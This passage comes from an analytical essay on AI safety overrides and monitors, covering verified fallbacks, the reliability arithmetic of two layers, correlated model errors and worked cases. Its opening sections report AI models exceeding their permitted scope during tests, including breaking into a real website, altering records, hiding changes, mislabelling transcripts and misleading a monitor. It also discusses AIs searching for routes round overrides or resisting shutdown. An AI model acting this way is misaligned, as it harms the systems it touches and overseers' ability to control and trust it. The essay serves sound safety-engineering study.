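Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes another incident, in which Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack and instead found and broke into a real website with the same name. The models in these incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Persistence seems to have mattered more than exceptional skill, so the fifth premise may apply to less capable models too.

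Newer models give up more often. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked 1% of the time or less. One possible reason for the difference between the two sets of tests is that Anthropic's included an exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope. A model that can succeed by permitted means has less reason to look for others. If this is right, models will work around an override less often when it leaves them a legitimate way to finish the task, or at least to report that the task is impossible.

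Designers may even want a model to look for another route when an override blocks it. Baheri and Wei's override, for example, led a language model to get confirmation before acting. The nearest unblocked strategy was the correct procedure in that case because the table of rules had blocked every worse option.

### Persistence and hostility

A model that works around an override may just be trying to finish its task, without being opposed to oversight. A hostile model would act against its monitor even when the monitor wasn't in its way, for example by hiding evidence or weakening future checks.

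Anthropic puts its four incidents in the first category. The models did not leave their assigned exercises, work with other agents or conceal what they had done, and some tried to stop. Anthropic's investigators call the problem recklessness. Anthropic is assessing its own products here, and the evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

In other tests, models have done more than persist. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe scenarios in which a model acts against the user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The models' actions included altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. The researchers designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so the results show that models can act this way but don't measure how often they do.

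Whether a model is persistent or hostile affects which safeguards are likely to work. A persistent model leaves accurate logs, so people can find and correct the problem afterwards. It may also respond to better information. When investigators replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic's internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. In replays, however, it usually carried on, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions would do little against a hostile model, and investigators would have reason to doubt its logs.

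Sabotage can be hard to distinguish from persistence at a task, because persistence alone gives a model a reason to evade anything that blocks its goal. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor even though Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. That difference falls well short of sabotage, but persistence doesn't explain it.

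### Avoiding the conflict altogether

Yudkowsky concludes that designers should not set themselves against a capable AI in the first place. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that, by design, human operators and an artificial general intelligence "should never come into conflict". If the AI has an off switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, not how to guard it. If the AI isn't ready for the internet, they should first ask how to build one that would do nothing there even if it got access.

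The reasoning follows from the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An AI that looks for a way out of a sealed computer may consider methods its designers never imagined. If safety depends on the AI searching and finding nothing, the designers have to out-think the search, so it is safer never to run it. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to avoid depending on a failed search. Designers can make the AI's aims good enough that they don't mind if its search succeeds, or they can keep it from thinking about that domain at all. Preventing a bad search from succeeding is only the second line of defence.

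The principle still allows overrides. Yudkowsky compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they design the core not to melt. He would still keep an AI under development off the internet. But if it tried to escape, he thinks the designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed, rather than congratulate themselves on the barrier.

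Anthropic's workarounds are a good reason to take this seriously, since the company's barriers repeatedly turned out to have holes. Nobody yet knows how to follow the principle fully, however. Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, asks designers to consider for every safeguard how to keep it from creating a conflict. The off switch shows how difficult that is:

- An AI that wants the switch to exist may still want nobody to press it.
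- If it wants people to be able to press the switch whenever they choose, it may try to influence their choice.
- If it accepts being switched off, it may first build another system to finish the task.
- If the designers try to keep it from thinking about the switch, any accurate picture of the world will still contain one.

Arbital therefore calls the implementation a major open problem.

Sha's approach seems to contradict the principle, because a Simplex monitor is designed without assuming that the policy is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's "dependability" perspective likewise doesn't rely on the AI component being trustworthy. Both positions make sense in their own domains. If a controller's only output is one number that sets the brakes, an adversarial search can't find another way to cause harm, and the proof covers even a hostile policy. The principle matters when nobody can list all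 the ways the model can affect the world. Designers then can't rely on the override to hold, so the model's own inclinations become part of the safety case.

### World models and proofs

A more ambitious reply is to let the override reason about much more of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification, or that the probability of leaving it is below some limit. The British research agency ARIA based its Safeguarded AI programme on this approach.

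The three components would replace the car's braking formula with something that could cover a system such as a chemical plant. If they worked, the first and third premises would no longer hold for that plant, because engineers would have a written specification and a way to calculate consequences. The proof would also be valid no matter how capable the AI proposing the actions was.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the proposal as an exception among AI safety frameworks, most of which rely on attacking the model in tests and then adjusting it. They compare such adjustment with "the fox guarding the henhouse". But they object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps by which engineers make a critical system safe:

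| Step | Covered by the proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Yes, with the world model |
| 2. State what the system should do | No |
| 3. Work out what could cause harm | No |
| 4. Write the safety requirements | Yes, with the specification |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | No |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | No |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Yes, with the verifier |
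| 8. Argue that the whole system is safe | No |

They consider the third, fifth and eighth steps the most important, difficult and likely to fail. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and that all of them trace back to failures in checking the requirements, which may in turn implicate earlier steps. In the 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A better verifier would only have proved that MCAS met its stated requirements.

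This is a strong objection to proof as a complete solution, but the aircraft record makes it look stronger than it is. Verification rarely fails in aviation because the industry has learned to verify conventional software well. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that learned systems are hard to verify because nobody understands in detail how they work. Progress on the seventh step would therefore be more useful for AI than for aircraft.

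A proof is also no more reliable than its world model. The probability of harm is at most the probability that the proof allows plus the probability that the model leaves out something decisive. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, but the world model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the limit on the total risk is about one in 1,000, and a tighter proof would hardly lower it.

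Partial confidence that a system has no faults is still valuable when engineers combine it with testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that if a system has run for n hours without failure, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about even. If engineers already had good reason to be 95% confident that it had no faults, they could expect about 10n more hours from the same record. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems with learned components. It might apply to a small verified override around such a component, if the override's assumptions about its surroundings are sound.

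World models will probably be good enough first for things that people built to be predictable, such as computer programs, chips and industrial plants. An accurate model of how a million readers will respond to an answer is much further away. This approach therefore helps least in the uses where the first and third premises are strongest.

### Where the premises hold

The argument refutes the idea that one override can make a general model safe in every use, but it doesn't rule out an override for a particular use. Whether its premises hold depends on what the model may do in that use and what happens if it stops.

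| Use of the model | Premises that hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a few narrow tools and work it can abandon | None that matters | A program can check every option, so looking for another route finds nothing |
| Coding agent in an isolated sandbox | 1 and 2, for the code it delivers | The boundary contains the agent but not a hidden flaw in its finished program |
| Agent with open internet access | 2, 3 and 5, and often 1 | It has too many routes to list, and other people react to what it does |
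| Chat model refusing dangerous requests | 1 and 2 in part | Classifiers only approximate the harm, but refusal is a safe fallback |
| Model giving personal advice | 1, 2 and 3 | The harm depends on the reader and may appear much later |
| Agent running a service that cannot pause | 4, and sometimes others | Stopping is itself harmful |

For the first of these uses, the result assumes that the engineers' list of facts and outcomes is complete and that the sandbox or tool interface has no flaw. For the chat model, the fifth premise applies mainly to the user, who can reword a request after each refusal, whereas the model has no goal of its own at stake.

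A single setting can move a system from one row of the table to another. In Anthropic's four incidents, the engineers believed they were running an agent in an isolated sandbox, but the agent had open internet access. Rijo reports that Anthropic, after its October review, switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools had blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those workarounds.

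## Choosing between the two and combining them

Most general models will need both an override and a policy that is fairly safe by itself. Developers may estimate the combined risk by multiplying the two failure rates, which is sound for some monitors but far too optimistic for others. If the policy attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one harmful action out of 100, the estimate is that harm gets through in one task out of 100,000.

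### A monitor that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out one case in which engineers may multiply probabilities. The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Sizewell B has two protection channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all.

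Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The first step holds because B never fails if it is perfect. This step also makes the conservative assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The second step holds because B's design is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so A's failure on one demand doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

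The argument treats p_A and p_B as known numbers. In practice assessors only have beliefs about them, and a misunderstood requirement could spoil both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for common causes and assume that both channels fail whenever one is present. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British civil nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. The total is then about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. Past a certain point, engineers can lower the total substantially only by addressing the common causes.

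Assessors who can't put a single number on each channel can multiply the claims and add the doubts, a rule that Littlewood and Rushby quote from later work. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

The same reasoning covers a policy with a monitor, with C replaced by a term for whatever the two share, such as a sensor. The reasoning suits the verified overrides of aircraft and cars well. A proof doesn't make p_B zero, since the specification or the proof tool may be wrong, but Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. This kind of doubt doesn't average out over a fleet. If 10,000 drones carry the same monitor and p_B is 1%, there is a 99% chance that none of the monitors has a design fault and a 1% chance that all of them have the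 same one.

### A monitor that sometimes misses

A learned monitor that has missed even one harmful action is imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the theorem's bound is p_A, the same as it would be without a monitor. The monitor may still help a good deal. How much it helps depends on m, the share of the policy's own harmful actions that the monitor misses. Harm gets through at the rate p_A × m. If the policy fails once in 1,000 tasks, an m of 5% gives 5 failures in 100,000 tasks, and an m of 60% gives 60.

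The same monitor can have either miss rate, depending on how its developers test it. Suppose one task in 100 is hard for both the policy and the monitor.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Policy attempts harm | Monitor would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| Hard | 1% | 9% | 66% |
| Average over all tasks | | 0.1% | 5% |

Developers who test the monitor on harmful actions spread evenly over all tasks will measure a 5% miss rate. But nine out of ten of the policy's failures happen in hard tasks, where the monitor is at its worst, so the monitor misses 60% of the policy's failures overall. The true rate of harm is twelve times the product of the two average failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby cite the general formula for two fallible channels, in which the joint failure rate is the product of the average rates plus the covariance of the two rates across demands.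 In this example the product is 0.00005 and the covariance is about 0.00055. Engineers rarely know the covariance, so they can't calculate the joint rate from separate tests of the two parts.

They can measure m by collecting the policy's failures and checking how many the monitor would have missed. Twenty failures are enough to tell 5% from 60%, since the monitor would miss about one of them at 5% and about twelve at 60%. If the policy fails once in 1,000 tasks, collecting twenty failures takes around 20,000 tasks, run without the monitor in a setting where failures do no damage. They also need a way to recognise failures without relying on the monitor. The estimate applies only to ordinary use, because someone attacking the system will look for the hard tasks.

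### How often do layers fail together?

For language models, most of the evidence comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right. Harder questions explained little of this, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not restore much diversity. The worry is that as mistakes get harder for people to spot, people rely more on AI overseers, which are coming to make the same mistakes.

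A newer measure also accounts for how often two models go wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question. Among the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, the score is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose one model gives a certain wrong answer three times out of five, the other gives it twice, and all their other answers are right. Six pairings share the error and six are right on both sides, so the score is 6/19, or 32%. This measure suits a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the policy's, because such a monitor still raises an alarm when the two make different mistakes but misses a mistake they share.

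Answering exam questions differs from the job of a safety monitor, which has different instructions and may see different information. Anthropic's experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5 suggests that two copies of the same model don't necessarily fail together, so designers can lower m by changing what the monitor sees as well as by using a different model.

A monitor that is less accurate on average may even be the better choice. A monitor that misses 20% of harmful actions, whichever policy produces them, would let through 2 of this policy's failures in 10,000. The monitor in the table lets through 6 in 10,000, even though it misses only 5% on average.

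Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about research priorities in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. To see where real methods lie between these extremes, they compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

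Three of the techniques are inexpensive and fit today's way of training models: learning from human judgements, learning from another model's judgements, and using a weaker system's feedback to train a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, and the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion between models. The shared conditions include a model pretending early in training to have the goals its developers want, and work that is hardly easier to check than to do. Combining the three methods therefore adds much less protection than their number suggests.

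Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, with methods that find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They write that this combination would prevent almost all the failure modes. According to their table, however, both techniques are vulnerable to one of the most worrying failure modes, in which a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously outside it. The only one of the seven techniques that avoids this problem is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act, and it would probably be much less capable than competing systems.

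These ratings come from argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They also left monitoring out of the comparison. Still, the analysis gives a reason to want at least one layer that doesn't come from training a language model, such as a spending limit, which can't generalise badly.

### Using one layer to spare the other

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can establish independence well enough to rely on it. Validating it poses the same difficulty as showing extreme reliability by testing, and some situations are hard for every system. They ask whether any test set for Cruise's robotaxi would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. One can still gain modest confidence in independence or notice signs that it is absent.

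Their alternative comes from nuclear power. A plant has an operational control system that runs it efficiently, a limitation system that returns it to a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system exists because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and it almost certainly makes them rarer.

In a car, the arrangement can be justified without claiming that the learned parts fail independently. Suppose the driving software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake can't identify the object and would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A second learned system, concerned only with safety, could detect an unknown obstruction earlier and change lanes. If this second system fails, the brake still works. Internalised safety can play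 the same role as the second system, making a crude but dependable override tolerable because the override is rarely needed.

The layers need to be designed together for this to work. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a policy may plan a manoeuvre that is both safe and efficient but would set off the emergency system, so the policy has to take rough account of that system's limits. Training the policy with the override in place is one way to achieve this.

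### When to leave the override out

Hobbs and colleagues warn that an override also adds cost, complexity, components that can fail, and more places for an attacker to get in, and that it requires more evidence for certification. They advise against one if a simple controller would meet the requirements, if ordinary simulation and testing give adequate confidence, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They also consider it needlessly complicated if failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. That leaves critical systems that need a complex or learned controller which engineers cannot certify by ordinary means.

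False alarms can also determine whether a monitor is worth using. Suppose an agent does $100,000 of damage in one job out of 1,000, and a monitor misses 5% of these failures. Over 1,000 jobs, the monitor prevents $95,000 of damage on average. If it also halts 20 harmless jobs at $200 each, the false alarms cost $4,000 and the monitor is well worth having. If the work can't pause and each halt costs $10,000, the false alarms cost $200,000, more than twice what the monitor saves.

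A monitor can cause such harm while working exactly as specified. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

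### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to build systems that use AI safely. They regard aligning an opaque model as intractable, and containing one as a hard but familiar engineering problem. They think regulators should examine the deployed system and its surroundings as well as the model, and should require or reward external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms where the risk is high. They also want model developers to provide interfaces that let companies using a model attach their own checks.

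This goes too far as a general rule, because it gives little help where nobody can build a good external check. Bloomfield and Rushby want any AI-based checkers to be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". But demonstrating that a learned checker is reliable is the same sort of problem as demonstrating that a learned policy is, though it may be easier because the checker has a narrower job. Bloomfield and Rushby also call internal tuning welcome and necessary, though insufficient, which is milder than the slogan.

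The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether the term "guardrails" is over-simplistic, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The term is misleading in one respect, because a classifier stops only the requests it recognises, whereas a roadside barrier stops cars whatever their drivers intend.

Safety engineers commonly rank removing a hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then adding physical or technical barriers, then relying on procedures and warnings. For an agent, taking away the command line ranks above checking each command, which ranks above instructing the agent to be careful. The F-16's history fits this ranking, since one automatic recovery system achieved more than six warning systems. Training is harder to place because it acts on the source of the hazard, as removal does, but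 nobody can confirm that the hazard is gone.

Anthropic relies on training more than Bloomfield and Rushby would. In its published constitution for Claude, it asks the model to have good values and also to accept human correction, even when it disagrees. Anthropic wants both because training may leave a model with mistaken values that nobody has noticed, and people would then need to be able to correct it. If the model instead fails to accept correction, good values should limit the damage.

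Both layers sit inside one policy and come from the same training, so a model that generalises badly could lose both together. The second layer, accepting correction, also makes external overrides more reliable, because the model is less likely to tamper with them or look for a way around them. Training a model to accept correction therefore supports an override even when it can't replace one. Anthropic also runs external classifiers.

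The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a safety argument may rest on the model's own behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby are right that the argument can avoid relying on that behaviour at all when a simple boundary can contain the hazard. For harmful advice, the argument may have to rest mostly on the model's behaviour.

### Who runs the model

An external override works only where someone who wants it controls the path between the model and its effects. A company controls that path when it serves a model from its own computers, but users control it once the company publishes the weights. Suppose the model attempts harm in one task out of 1,000 and the company's monitor misses 5% of the attempts. The hosted service then does harm in 5 tasks out of 100,000, while an unmodified downloaded copy running without the monitor does harm in 100. Fine-tuning can raise that rate further.

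A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore judge the model by its own failure rate after a serious attempt to remove its safety training by fine-tuning. If the model is then too dangerous, the remaining options are to leave more out of the training data, offer the model only as a service, or not release it. A monitor shipped with the weights is still useful to honest users who want protection from accidents and hidden instructions in web pages, but it offers no protection against a user who wants to cause harm.

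Other people control some of the later steps, and their checks don't depend on which model someone used. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a DNA synthesis company can screen its orders. These checks are also overrides, applied at the last point before the harm. No such checkpoint exists for a persuasive lie or for working malicious code.

### A procedure for choosing

The conditions for a verified override, the arithmetic of two layers and the question of control suggest an order for making the decisions. This order applies to each hazard separately, because a system may need different answers for different hazards.

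1. Estimate how often the policy would cause the harm by itself and how bad one failure would be. If proof or testing already gives enough confidence, leave the override out.
2. Try to remove the hazard by changing the job. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs no sophisticated perception if it runs on its own isolated track.
3. Find out who controls the last step before an action takes effect, and put the override there. If the user controls it, count only the policy's own safety and any checks that outsiders make.
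4. Look for a boundary that ordinary software can check, using information the policy can't alter. The boundary may block many harmless actions as long as the system stays useful.
5. Test the fallback from every state in which it might have to act. If stopping is dangerous in some of them, move the check to an earlier moment when stopping is still safe, or build a fallback that can carry on.
6. If the boundary and the fallback both hold up, verify the override and rest the safety argument on it. Train the policy to need it rarely.
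7. If only a learned monitor can recognise the harm, measure its miss rate on the policy's own failures and add up the cost of its false alarms. Then train the policy until its failure rate times the miss rate is acceptable. If it never is, don't use the policy for this job.
8. After deployment, watch for early signs that either layer is getting worse.

For the last step, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are checks on lesser claims that should hold if the system is working as intended. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Coming closer doesn't mean the car has hit anyone, but if one car does it often, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design may be at fault. The number of times an override intervenes is another indicator, and it can rise long before the override misses an unsafe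 action.

### Four cases

Bloomfield and Rushby use a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, as their example of a system that conventional software can guard completely. A navigation system finds the drone's position, and a guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. A drone flying at 15 m/s that can slow by 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop. Half a second's delay adds 7.5 metres and position error adds up to 5 metres, so the override should act 35 metres inside the boundary. A multi-rotor drone can then hover, but a fixed-wing drone needs room to circle.

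If the policy would cross the fence on 1 flight in 1,000 and the override has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 crossing in 100,000 flights. But if the policy and the override both use GPS, and false GPS readings carry the drone out on 10 flights in 100,000, the total rises to 11 in 100,000. A second source of position would then help far more than a better policy or another proof. The fence also doesn't protect people inside it, so the hazard to them has to go through the procedure separately.

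For a humanoid robot on stairs, the fifth step is difficult because no simple fallback works halfway up. Most of the safety has to be in the policy, as it was in the robot that Yang and colleagues trained, but a demonstration like theirs is not enough evidence for daily use. If a robot climbs 50 flights a day and falls once in every 1,000 flights, it falls every 20 days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, its makers need about 3,000 flights without a fall.

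An override is still useful at the foot of the stairs, where stopping is safe. Ordinary software can block the climb unless the battery has enough charge, the joints have passed a self-test and sensors on the staircase detect nobody on it. The last check keeps people out of the way of a fall, though it doesn't make one less likely.

A company whose agent pays invoices can keep the payment credentials in a separate program and let the agent only request payments. That program can enforce a daily total of $2,000, pay only approved suppliers and delay the first payment to a new supplier by a day. If someone reviews the accounts every three days, the agent can lose at most $6,000 before a person looks, whichever model it runs on and however often it retries. Stopping payments is usually harmless because most suppliers can wait a day, though a payroll may need a person on call.

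The limits don't prevent the agent from paying a false invoice in the name of an approved supplier. Catching these invoices takes judgement, so the policy and a learned monitor have to do it. With 2,000 invoices a month and one mistake in 1,000, the agent would pay two false invoices a month without a monitor. A monitor that misses 5% of the agent's mistakes would reduce this to about one false invoice every ten months, but a monitor that misses 60% would still let through more than one a month. It is therefore worth giving the monitor different information from the agent, such as the supplier's past invoices but not the agent's reasoning, and using a model from another developer.

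An open-ended adviser, a model that answers whatever people ask about their health, money and relationships, has no boundary that ordinary software could check. For a few serious, recognisable hazards, such as help with chemical weapons, a classifier that triggers a refusal is worth using despite its false alarms. For the rest, safety has to come mainly from training, along with tests over long conversations and follow-up on what happened to people who took the advice.

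The second step of the procedure helps most here. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a product built for medical advice doesn't need to be able to ask its language model about chemical weapons or hacking, so its makers can block those hazards entirely. A clinic that uses the model only to sort appointment requests by urgency can go further by using fixed rules to send every mention of chest pain to a nurse, and by comparing the model's other decisions with what doctors later found. The general adviser has no such rule to fall back on, and if people download it, it has no classifier either.
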